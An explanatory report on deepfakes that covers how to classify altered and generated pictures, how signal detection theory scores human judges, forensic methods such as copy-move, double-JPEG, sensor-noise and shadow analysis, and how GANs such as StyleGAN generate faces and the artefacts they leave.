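# Deepfakes and photographs: why generated faces are hard to tell from real ones, and what detection can do

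## What does a viewer have to judge in a picture of a face?

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that was made or altered with deep learning and can pass for genuine. Deep learning means training neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers, on large collections of examples. A network trained on enough photographs of faces can produce a portrait of a person who never lived, or put one person's face on another person's body in a video. The word first appeared on Reddit in late 2017 and meant only face swaps, according to *AMMeBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of misleading media by researchers at Google and several fact-checking groups. The word now covers AI-made pictures, video and sound in general.

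Photographs misled people long before 2017. A viewer who wonders whether a portrait is "real" may be asking whether a camera recorded the scene, whether anyone has altered the recording, or whether the caption is true.

### Camera, alteration and caption

A picture can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. For example, a bank might print an unedited computer-generated portrait in a leaflet about fraud, above the line "This woman does not exist". No camera recorded her, but nobody has tampered with the file, and the caption is true.

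A school photographer might notice that one boy blinked in the class picture and paste in his open eyes from another shot. The camera did record the class, and the names and year underneath are correct, so the only fault is the alteration.

A real photograph can also deceive through its caption alone. For example, a press photographer might photograph a juror leaving a courthouse in 2015, and ten years later a stranger might post the unaltered file as a picture of the defendant in a murder trial. Examining the pixels can't expose this, because only the caption is false.

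Dufour and colleagues call cases like the juror's "context manipulation" and sort them by whether the false detail concerns the date, the place, the subject's identity or the circumstances. They group altered and wholly synthetic pictures under "content manipulation". Context manipulation was the most common type among the image-based claims in their sample, which drew on some 136,000 fact checks and ended in November 2023. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so this ranking applies to the claims they checked and not to everything that people post. Even so, a viewer who worries only about AI will overlook many misleading pictures.

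It helps to ask separately whether a camera took the picture and whether someone altered it, because a search may turn up the original of an altered photograph, but a generated portrait never had one.

Both questions have borderline cases. Many phones automatically merge several frames into one picture, and IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary news organisations use to label how a picture was made, has had a separate entry for such pictures since 2024. They still count as captures from real life. Almost every published photograph has been cropped or colour-corrected, so a rule against all alteration would exclude nearly all of them.

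The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks on synthetic output but exempts standard editing, so the European Commission (2026) had to draw this line in its guidelines on the Act. Its test is whether a change affects the meaning, style or intent of the content. Removing red-eye, sharpening, minor cropping and blurring a face are exempt, but replacing a face or altering someone's skin colour or body shape is not. The Commission also exempts turning black and white into colour, which is debatable for old pictures. The software estimates the colours, and a viewer who takes them for a record of what someone wore will sometimes be wrong.

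### The kinds of picture

The definition of a deepfake at the head of this section depends on what the picture looks like. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. A deepfake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and it must be content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a person who could plausibly exist. A generated portrait of nobody in particular can therefore qualify, but a dragon or an elephant driving a car cannot. The Commission also distinguishes authenticity, which concerns a picture's source and how it came about, from truthfulness, which concerns the facts it conveys. This distinction is close to the one between the first two questions and the caption question.

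Context also matters in the legal definition. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, special effects in a film are unlikely to count as deepfakes, because the audience does not expect them to be authentic. The portrait in the bank's leaflet is a deepfake in the sense used here, since it would pass for a photograph without its caption. Whether it is one in law might depend on who would read the leaflet. This matters because, since 2 August 2026, people and companies that use AI professionally have had to label the deepfakes they publish.

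A generated face is a still image of a face, produced entirely by a neural network. The person may be invented or someone real, such as a film star. A face swap replaces only the face in a genuine video or photograph and leaves the rest, including the body, the room and the light, in place.

Traditional manipulation is any alteration of a genuine recording without deep learning: retouching, splicing two pictures together, cloning one patch over another, cropping, or changing the speed of a video. Some researchers call the results "cheapfakes".

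A local edit is a change to one part of a genuine photograph that leaves the other pixels nearly as they were, whatever tool is used. The photographer who pasted in the boy's eyes by hand made a local edit that was also traditional manipulation. If the photographer had used an AI tool to open the eyes, the same small change would have been a deepfake. IPTC has separate labels for human editing with non-generative tools and editing with generative AI.

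An archival photograph survives from an earlier time, usually in a collection, and most people now see it as a digital copy. The file is then a picture of a picture, so IPTC has different labels for scans of negatives, transparencies and paper prints. For these files, the question of whether a camera made the picture has two parts, because a scanner made the file and a camera presumably made the print. The scan also reproduces any retouching on the print.

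| Kind of picture | Did a camera record the scene? | Has anyone altered the recording? | A typical false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated face | No | There is no recording to alter | Presents an invented person as real |
| Face swap | Yes, except for the face | Yes | Names the person whose face the network put in |
| Traditional manipulation | Yes | Yes, without deep learning | Treats the altered version as what the camera saw |
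| Local edit | Yes | Yes, in one part | Treats the changed part as original |
| Archival photograph | Yes, before a scanner copied it | Sometimes, often long ago | Gives the wrong date, place or name |

### Scoring a viewer

Experiments on generated faces usually test only whether people can tell if a picture was taken with a camera. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed people one face at a time, with no time limit, and asked whether it was a real photo or a computer-generated image. This isolates what people can judge from the image alone, but it removes information they rely on outside the laboratory, such as where a picture came from and who posted it.

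Suppose two viewers each look at 100 generated faces and 100 photographs in random order. Viewer A calls 40 of the generated faces and 20 of the photographs fake. Viewer B is more suspicious and calls 80 of the generated faces and 60 of the photographs fake.

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces called fake (hits) | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Photographs called fake (false alarms) | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
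| Correct answers in all | 40 + 80 = 120 of 200 | 80 + 40 = 120 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

From here on, a hit means calling a generated face generated. Recall, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of fakes that the viewer flags as fake, 40% for A and 80% for B. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine pictures that the viewer flags as fake, 20% for A and 60% for B. Neither number means much without the other, since anyone can reach 100% recall by calling every picture fake.

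Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, depends on the mix of generated and real pictures. If A and B judge as before but only 10 of 1,000 pictures are generated, A gets about 80% right and B about 40%. A third person who calls every picture real scores 99% while catching no fakes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real pictures accepted, doesn't depend on the mix. It stays at 60% for A and B, and the person who always answers "real" gets 50%, the same as chance.

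### Sensitivity and response bias

A and B have the same balanced accuracy but behave very differently. Signal detection theory describes the difference with two numbers, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

The theory assumes that every face looks artificial to the viewer to some degree. Generated faces look somewhat more artificial on average, but the two groups overlap, so some photographs look more artificial than some generated faces. The viewer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "fake" for any face that looks more artificial than that. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between those averages.

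With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area under the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Four fifths lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.8) is 0.84, and by symmetry z(0.2) is −0.84. Similarly, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.4) is −0.25.

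For viewer A, d′ is −0.25 − (−0.84), or 0.59, and c is +0.55. For viewer B, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, also 0.59, and c is −0.55. The two are equally good at telling generated faces from photographs, but they use different cut-offs. A calls a face fake only if it looks at least 0.84 standard deviations more artificial than the average photograph. B's cut-off is 0.25 standard deviations below that average, so B calls most photographs fake too. If an alarming news story shifted A's cut-off to B's, A's recall would double, but A would be no better at telling the two kinds of face apart.

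A d′ of zero means the viewer does no better than chance, and a negative value means the viewer tends to mistake each group for the other. If a viewer favors neither answer and the two groups are equally common, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct, a d′ of 2 to 84%, and a d′ of 3 to 93%.

A and B have the same accuracy as well as the same d′ only because their biases are equal and opposite. In general, viewers with the same accuracy can differ in d′. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of teaching notes, gives two cases that are both 80% correct. One has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, for a d′ of 1.68; the other has 98% and 38%, for a d′ of 2.36. Viewers with the same d′ can also differ in accuracy. A viewer with A's d′ who was so trusting that they flagged only 2 real photographs in 100 would catch about 7 generated faces in 100 and score roughly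 53%, close to the score expected from guessing, despite being as able as A to tell the two kinds of face apart.

Viewers may lean towards judging a face to be real. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) point to truth-default theory in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. The theory holds that people assume information is authentic until something makes them suspicious.

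The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit, which researchers define differently. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, count a hit when someone calls a synthetic face "not real". This report does the same, so a positive c means a leaning towards "real". Ivory and colleagues count a hit when someone calls a human face real, so their positive c means a leaning towards "synthetic". *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* also has negative values of c for people who favour "real". Switching between the two conventions reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

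As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is free of response bias only if both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. This can be checked with confidence ratings but not with simple yes-or-no answers. The formulas also fail when a viewer flags no photographs or catches every fake, because z is then infinite. The most common fix is to count zero errors as half an error, so that 0 in 100 becomes 0.5 in 100.

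Researchers can also avoid this problem by showing viewers two faces side by side, one generated and one photographed, and asking which is generated. Gray and colleagues ran this version as well. A general habit of suspicion doesn't affect the score, because the viewer has to pick exactly one of the two. On the same assumptions as before, A and B would each choose correctly about 66% of the time.

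That 66% is also an AUC, or "area under the curve", the measure that engineers most often report for detection software. The curve plots recall against false-alarm rate as the threshold for calling a picture fake moves from one extreme to the other. A detector typically gives each picture a score for how likely it is to be fake, and AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine picture. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Somebody still has to choose a threshold before the software can label pictures "fake" or "real", and that threshold does the same job as a viewer's criterion. Even a detector with an excellent AUC will reject half of all genuine photographs if its operator sets the threshold low enough.

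## How were photographs manipulated before AI, and what traces did that leave?

Before AI, editors had to fit new material into a scene that already had its own light, perspective and grain, and most traces came from mismatches between the two. The unaltered photograph may also survive for comparison.

### Darkroom methods

Before computers, retouchers worked by hand on the print or the negative. To remove a person, a retoucher could paint the background over the figure on a large print. An airbrush, which sprays a fine mist of pigment, helped imitate the soft tones of sky or skin. The retoucher then photographed the finished print to get a new negative for making clean copies.

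A retoucher's paint sits on the surface of the first print, where slanting light can reveal it. Copies of that print are flat, so an examiner has to look for smooth patches without grain, outlines that look drawn, or a stray hand or shadow that the retoucher missed.

A Soviet press photograph from the 1930s showed Joseph Stalin beside a canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police. After Yezhov's execution in 1940, retouchers removed him and filled the space with water. The earlier version survives, so historians can show what changed.

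Photographers could also combine negatives. They covered part of the printing paper, exposed the rest through one negative, then covered the exposed part and printed a second negative into the gap. The seam can show as a pale or dark line or a sudden change of grain. The sun might also shine from the left on one person and from the right on another, or the perspective may not match because the cameras stood at different heights.

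### Digital methods

Splicing does the same job on a computer. The editor copies a person out of one photograph, pastes the pixels into another, scales and rotates them to fit, softens the outline and adjusts the colours. Mismatched light or perspective can reveal the splice, and both source photographs may still be online.

A splice also leaves traces that are invisible to the eye. When software enlarges or rotates the pasted part, it calculates new pixels from their neighbours, which creates a regular pattern. The pasted part may also be noisier or smoother than its surroundings. Researchers have used both clues to find splices, according to *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026).

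Cloning copies one part of a photograph over another. For example, an editor might hide a parked car under a patch of road from a few metres away. The patch usually matches its new surroundings well in light, colour and noise, but every crack and pebble in it now appears twice. Editors also erase things with brushes, blurring or automatic fill tools, which can leave a patch with too little texture or the shadow of an object that has been removed.

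Retouching and warping alter what is already in the photograph. An editor might smooth the skin or move pixels to widen a smile. Nothing is pasted in, so there is no seam to find, but warping leaves the same kind of pattern as scaling and can bend straight lines behind the face.

*Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) describes a digital forgery that harmed an innocent man, Veerender Jubbal. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, newspapers and social media users spread the picture as a photograph of one of the attackers. The original, which survives, shows Jubbal photographing himself in a mirror with an iPad. The forgers replaced the iPad with a Qur'an. Because Jubbal was facing the mirror squarely, the camera had to be visible in the reflection, but the forged version showed no camera.

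### Finding duplicated regions

A program that looks for cloning can't compare every region with every other, because a photograph of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels contains about 1.9 million overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which make some 1.8 trillion pairs. *Detection of copy-move forgery in digital images based on DCT* (Wandji, Sun and Kue, 2013) uses a common shortcut. Its program describes each block with a list of numbers from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses the block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns. It sorts the lists the way a dictionary sorts words, so that similar blocks end up side by side, and measures how much neighbouring lists differ.

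A single pair of matching blocks is weak evidence of copying, because one patch of sky looks much like another. All the blocks in a copied region move together, so programs that detect copying usually look for many matching pairs with the same displacement, such as 200 pixels to the right and 40 down.

Wandji and colleagues report that their method still works after slight rotation, scaling, blurring, added noise or JPEG compression. Stronger changes can alter the numbers so much that the copies no longer end up near each other. Identical windows on an office block can cause false matches. A patch taken from a different photograph has no duplicate for the method to find.

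Correctly matching a copied region to its source doesn't show which of the two is the original. *Discriminating Original Region from Duplicated One in Copy-Move Forgery* (2019) presents a method that compares the texture around the borders of the two regions. The method identified the forged region with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Detecting a second JPEG save

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by rounding. The software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to turn each block into 64 numbers, called coefficients. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Larger steps give smaller files and lower quality.

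If someone opens a JPEG, edits it and saves it again, the software rounds numbers that it has rounded before. *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) gives the formula:

stored value = round( round(F / Q₁) × Q₁ / Q₂ )

F is the original coefficient, Q₁ the step size of the first save and Q₂ that of the second. Suppose Q₁ is 5 and Q₂ is 3. After the first save every coefficient is a multiple of 5, and the second save treats these multiples as follows:

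| After the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Stored value | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

No coefficient ends up as 1, 4, 6 or 9. A chart of how often each value occurs therefore has gaps in a regular pattern, while the chart for a picture saved once falls smoothly on both sides of zero. In real files the missing values are usually rare rather than absent, because the software also rounds pixel values between the two saves.

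A second save proves little by itself, since people crop and brighten JPEGs for innocent reasons and many websites recompress uploads, so analysts look for differences within the picture. If a forger pastes a face into a JPEG and saves the result, the background has been saved twice on the same grid of blocks. The face's earlier grid lines up with the new one in only one of 64 possible alignments. In the other 63, the face lacks the background's regular gaps. A program can mark the blocks without this pattern, an approach that *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) traces to Lin and colleagues.

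Heavy recompression defeats this method. If Q₁ is 3 and Q₂ is 20, each new value combines six or seven old ones, and the peaks and valleys almost vanish. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) notes that a second save at lower quality easily hides the trace. Two saves with identical steps also leave no gaps, because the second division returns the same whole numbers. Resizing the picture between saves breaks up the old grid.

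Error level analysis, a popular and much simpler test, resaves a picture once at a fixed quality and displays how much each area changes. The result depends on the quality of the original save, so the test is unreliable when the analyst doesn't know that quality. People still often take bright areas in the display as proof of editing.

### Matching sensor noise

Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a camera sensor respond to light slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours, always by about the same proportion. Engineers call this variation photo response non-uniformity (PRNU). The first computational method for identifying a camera from its PRNU appeared in 2005, according to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024).

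Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, set out the standard procedure. The analyst collects pictures from the suspected camera, smooths each one with a noise filter and subtracts the smoothed version from the original. The remainder is mostly noise. Combining the remainders from many pictures (Loison and colleagues used 20 per phone) cancels much of the random part and leaves the sensor's fingerprint, K:

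K = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²)

For each pixel, D is the smoothed brightness and R is the remainder. The formula gives bright pictures more weight because a pixel that reads 1% high has a larger absolute error in strong light.

To test a questioned picture, the analyst extracts its noise in the same way and correlates it with the fingerprint, scaled by the picture's brightness. The software then repeats the comparison with the fingerprint shifted to other positions, where any match should be accidental. The score is the squared correlation at the correct position divided by the average squared correlation at the shifted positions. Analysts have often used 60 as the threshold for a match.

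The same comparison, made region by region, can expose an edit. A face pasted from another camera's photograph lacks the original camera's fingerprint, and a cloned patch has the fingerprint of a different part of the sensor.

The analyst needs the camera itself or a set of pictures known to come from it. A film photograph has no sensor fingerprint, and a scan of one has only the scanner's. Uploading a picture can weaken the fingerprint, although *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) cites tests in which the method still worked on pictures downloaded from six social networks and photo-sharing sites.

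Modern phones cause a more basic problem. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) warned of false matches between recent devices and called for a rethink of the method. Loison and colleagues tested 1,200 pictures from 30 current phones and found that phones of the same model share a pattern from their image-processing software, which raises the score for the wrong phone as well as the right one. To hold false matches to 5%, they needed thresholds between 213 and 2,652, depending on the model and software version, and at those thresholds they recognised only 11% to 53% of true matches.

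The proposed remedy is to subtract the average score the same picture gets against other phones of the same model and software. With false matches still at 5%, the share of true matches recognised rose to between 44% and 94%, so the device's own fingerprint seems to remain detectable beneath the shared pattern. However, no group in the test had more than six phones, the method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates, and a 5% rate of false matches is far too high for a criminal case.

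### Checking shadows and reflections

Recompression doesn't change the direction of a shadow, so geometric methods can work on poor copies where the statistical methods fail. Light travels in straight lines, so a point on an object, the matching point on its shadow and the light source lie on one line, both in the scene and in a photograph of it.

Nightingale and colleagues explain how to use this. The analyst picks a clear point on a shadow, such as the tip of a lamppost's shadow, draws a line from it through the top of the lamppost, and then does the same for other objects. If there is only one light source, all the lines meet at a single point, which may lie far outside the frame. If the line for one object misses that point, someone has probably added the object or altered its shadow.

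Reflections in a flat mirror allow a similar test. The lines that join objects to their reflections are parallel in the scene, so perspective makes them converge on one vanishing point in a photograph, as railway tracks do. A line that misses that point indicates a false reflection.

Shadows can also contradict a caption. In 2016 Dinesh and Tarakeshwari Rathod offered photographs stamped 6.25 a.m. as proof that they had climbed Everest, but the shadows suggested a time closer to noon. Nepal's government concluded that they had faked the pictures and banned them from mountaineering there for ten years.

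The test requires well-defined points that the analyst can match with confidence. Overcast skies, rounded objects, several lamps or a curved mirror can make it impossible. It also cannot detect edits that leave shadows unchanged, such as whitened teeth, and a forger who understands the geometry can pass it by drawing a correct shadow.

People don't judge shadows well by eye. Nightingale and colleagues showed 102 people computer-generated street scenes, told them that each had a single light source and pointed out which lamppost to judge. The participants accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the false ones, a sensitivity (d′) of 0.41. Nightingale and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo, in which people caught nearly all the false shadows that ran in opposite directions but did little better than chance when the error was subtle.

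### How well people notice edits

Most viewers have no forensic software and judge photographs by eye. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, tested how well people can do this with photographs of people in everyday settings. They edited the pictures in five ways: airbrushing a face, adding or removing objects, distorting the geometry, falsifying a shadow, and all four together. Each participant saw ten scenes, half of them edited, with no time limit. They said whether each picture had been digitally altered and marked the altered area on a grid.

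In the first experiment, 707 people judged 66% of the pictures correctly. They located 45% of the edits, compared with 24% for random clicking, though only people who had answered "yes" went on to the grid. The second experiment used new photographs the researchers had taken themselves, so that no earlier edits or compression could interfere. Its 659 participants judged 62% correctly. Everyone had to mark an area, even after answering "no", and they located 56% of the edits, compared with 17% for random clicking. In 18% of cases people recognised an edited picture but marked the wrong place, and in another 10% they called the picture unaltered and then guessed the right place.

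In the second experiment, people noticed an edit more often the more it changed the colour and brightness of the pixels (a correlation of 0.80). Physical impossibility helped less than the researchers had expected, and people found added or removed objects more often than impossible shadows.

*Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 15,873 people. About half first watched a one-minute video about the kinds of edit, which helped only slightly. Sensitivity was again 0.56. People aged 60 to 75 scored 0.45, compared with 0.61 for those aged 15 to 30. Participants were often more confident than their accuracy justified. The strategy they mentioned most was checking shadows, but those who used it did no better than the rest. People who compared colour and brightness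 across the picture, zoomed in part by part or searched for repeated patterns did somewhat better.

This follow-up greatly widened the range of people but reused the same edits of the same six scenes. Other teams have reached similar results with other pictures. Schetinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images*, collected 17,208 answers on 177 pictures from forensic test collections. Anyone who called a picture forged had to click on the evidence. People found 46.5% of the forgeries and clicked on something valid; in another 16% of cases they gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Ignoring the clicks makes their answers comparable with the others:

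| Experiment | Edited pictures called altered | Genuine pictures called altered | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schetinger and colleagues, 2015 | 63% | 29% | 0.87 (from pooled answers) |
| Nightingale and colleagues, 2017, first experiment | 60% | 28% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, 2017, second experiment | 65% | 42% | 0.56 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, 2022 | 68% | 49% | 0.56 |

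People caught nearly the same share of edits in each of these experiments, but their false alarm rates differed. In the 2022 experiment, participants wrongly judged about half of the untouched photographs to be edited. The participants in all of these experiments knew they were looking for edits, which readers of a news feed usually don't.

In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) used pictures from a Reddit forum where hobbyists alter photographs. Participants who got no feedback judged 18 of 32 correctly, or 56%. Erased objects were the hardest edits to spot. Schetinger and colleagues had also found erasures the hardest, with people locating 38.5% of them, compared with 46.9% of regions copied within a picture and 59.4% of splices. Erasures may be harder to spot because they leave no odd object to notice.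 The 2017 experiments can't confirm or rule out this explanation because they counted added and removed objects together.

Small changes to a face can be almost invisible. In *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 40 people pairs of portraits, each for six seconds, and asked which face had been warped. People chose correctly 53.5% of the time (d′ ≈ 0.12) when a script had made small random changes, such as a slightly wider nose, and 71.1% of the time (d′ ≈ 0.79) when a professional artist had warped the faces to make them more attractive or change their expression.

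## How does a neural network make a photorealistic face?

A network that generates a face starts with random numbers and produces every pixel itself, whereas traditional manipulation alters an existing photograph. A generated face therefore has no seam between old and new material, and there is no original to look for. The network can still leave artefacts, which depend on how it works. Many experiments on viewers used faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), while most current image generators use diffusion models.

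### Training two networks against each other

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and estimates the probability that it is a training photograph rather than the generator's work. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

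At first the generator produces only noise. The training program then repeats two steps, many thousands of times:

1. It gives the discriminator a batch of photographs and a batch of generated pictures, and adjusts the discriminator so that its output rises for the photographs and falls for the generated pictures.
2. It makes a new batch of generated pictures and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's output for them rises.

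For the second step, the program calculates how a small change in each of the generator's settings would alter the picture and, in turn, the discriminator's output. The generator never receives a photograph, so all its information about faces comes through the discriminator.

The whole procedure has a single objective:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a photograph, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it, D is the discriminator's output, and E means the average. The first term reaches its maximum of zero when the discriminator outputs 1 for every photograph, and the second term reaches the same maximum when it outputs 0 for every generated picture. Step 1 therefore raises V and step 2 lowers it, which is why this is called a minimax objective.

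Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated pictures with near certainty, so the second term is almost flat and gives little indication of how to improve the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator becomes as good as possible. For any given picture, let p(real) be how common it is among photographs and p(generated) how common it is among the generator's pictures. That picture contributes this much to V:

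p(real) × log D + p(generated) × log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression is p(real)/D − p(generated)/(1 − D). It is zero at the maximum, so the best output is:

D = p(real) / (p(real) + p(generated))

If a certain kind of portrait is three times as common among photographs as among generated pictures, the best discriminator outputs 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, for it. If the generator makes every kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs among the photographs, the best discriminator outputs one half for every picture, which is no better than tossing a coin. V is then log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest V a generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only a perfect match reaches it.

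Real training stops short of this point. The proof that training reaches it assumes that the generator can represent any distribution of pictures and that the discriminator is trained to its best after every adjustment. Real networks have a limited number of settings, so they can't represent every distribution. Training the discriminator to its best each time would take too much computing, and with a finite set of photographs it would start to memorise them, so Goodfellow and colleagues adjusted it only once for each adjustment of the generator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs adds that the guarantee applies when training can change the two functions directly, whereas real training changes them only through the networks' settings.

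If the generator trains too long without the discriminator being updated, it may turn many different lists of random numbers into the same picture, which Goodfellow and colleagues call "the Helvetica scenario". Even if the discriminator's output stays at one half, this shows only that the discriminator can't tell generated pictures from real ones, and a person or another program may still be able to.

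### StyleGAN and its photographs

The best-known face GAN is StyleGAN, from the chip company Nvidia. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, along with a new training set, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), of 70,000 photographs, each 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They collected permissively licensed pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and used software to align and crop the faces. Automatic filters removed unsuitable pictures, and paid online workers removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. FFHQ varies more in age, ethnicity and background than the celebrity portraits researchers had used before, but it has the biases of what people upload to Flickr.

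Earlier generators fed the random numbers straight into the first layer. StyleGAN first passes a list of 512 random numbers, z, through an eight-layer mapping network, which turns it into another list of 512 numbers, w. Karras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a training set that contains no long-haired men. Because z follows a fixed distribution, a direct mapping from z to the picture has to be warped to avoid producing the missing combination, and hair length becomes entangled with sex. The distribution of w isn't fixed, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping and let each characteristic vary more independently.

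A second network then builds the picture. It starts from the same 4 by 4 grid for every face and repeatedly doubles the grid's width and height until it reaches 1,024 by 1,024. At each layer, w determines a "style" that sets the strength of the layer's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where in the picture some pattern occurs. The layer normalises each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts the result according to the style.

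Because each style acts at one scale, a user can take the coarse styles from one face and the fine styles from another. Karras and colleagues found that they control different things:

| Grid size | What the styles mainly control |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses |
| 16 to 32 | Smaller facial features, finer points of the hair style, open or closed eyes |
| 64 to 1,024 | Colours and fine texture |

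Each layer also receives fresh random noise, which determines details such as the position of individual hairs, stubble and pores but does not affect pose or identity. Without the noise, the faces look like paintings.

### Truncation

Unusual faces are rare among the training photographs, so the generator is likely to have difficulty learning to make them. Users can improve the average quality of the pictures, at the cost of some variety, by moving w towards its average, a method called truncation:

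w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The average of w over many random faces is w̄, and ψ (psi) is a number that the user chooses, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose ψ = 0.7 and one of the 512 numbers averages 0.2. A face with 1.2 in that place gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.9, and a face with −0.8 gets 0.2 + 0.7 × (−1.0) = −0.5. The same happens to the other 511 numbers, so every face stays in the same direction from the average but moves 30% closer to it. The faces also move closer to each other. In this example, the gap between the two faces' numbers shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4.

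At ψ = 0, every list of random numbers gives the same average face. Negative values of ψ give an "anti-face", which often differs from the original in age, hair length, glasses and sex. The 30% refers to distances in w, which don't exactly match how different two faces look to a person.

For their sample pictures, Karras and colleagues applied truncation (ψ = 0.7) only on grids up to 32 by 32, so that fine detail kept its full variety. Truncation is optional, so the "StyleGAN faces" in one experiment may look considerably more typical than those in another. This could affect the results, because psychologists have linked an average appearance to the impression that a face is real.

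### Artefacts in three versions

Nvidia's researchers traced several visible faults to particular parts of the network and changed those parts in the next version.

| Version | Artefact | Change that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (2018) | Blobs like water droplets | New normalisation in StyleGAN2 |
| StyleGAN (2018) | Teeth and eyes that stay put as the head turns | No progressive growing in StyleGAN2 |
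| StyleGAN2 (2019) | Hair and skin detail stuck to the screen in moving pictures | Filtering against aliasing in StyleGAN3 |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | Banded skin, patterns in glasses, wrong teeth | None within these three versions |

*Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) reports droplet-shaped flaws in nearly all faces from the first version of StyleGAN. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, attribute them to the normalisation step, which discards information about how strong one feature map is relative to another. A single huge value in a map raises the map's standard deviation, so dividing by that deviation shrinks all the other values. The size of this spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, and the spike appears in the picture as a droplet. StyleGAN2 instead rescales the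 layer's settings using a statistical estimate of the standard deviation, so a spike no longer shrinks the other values, and the droplets disappeared. Karras and colleagues call it puzzling that the droplets survived training, since the discriminator should have been able to detect such a regular fault.

Progressive growing is a training method that begins with tiny pictures and adds larger layers one at a time. Each size temporarily serves as the final output, so the network learns to put sharp details in preferred places. In one example, this keeps the teeth aligned with the camera while the face turns away. StyleGAN2 instead trains all its layers from the start. Its pictures still looked like sharpened versions of half-size ones until the researchers doubled the number of feature maps in the largest layers.

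*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2021) addresses a fault in StyleGAN2. When a generated head turns, hairs and skin texture stay at the same pixel positions. The cause is aliasing, the effect that makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television. When the network enlarges its grids, faint traces of the grid remain, and later layers amplify them into texture with a fixed position. The paper's network, StyleGAN3, filters out these traces at every layer and drops the per-pixel noise.

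The change helps video much more than still portraits. Researchers often score generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better. On FFHQ, StyleGAN2 scored 2.70 and the two variants of StyleGAN3 scored 2.79 and 3.07.

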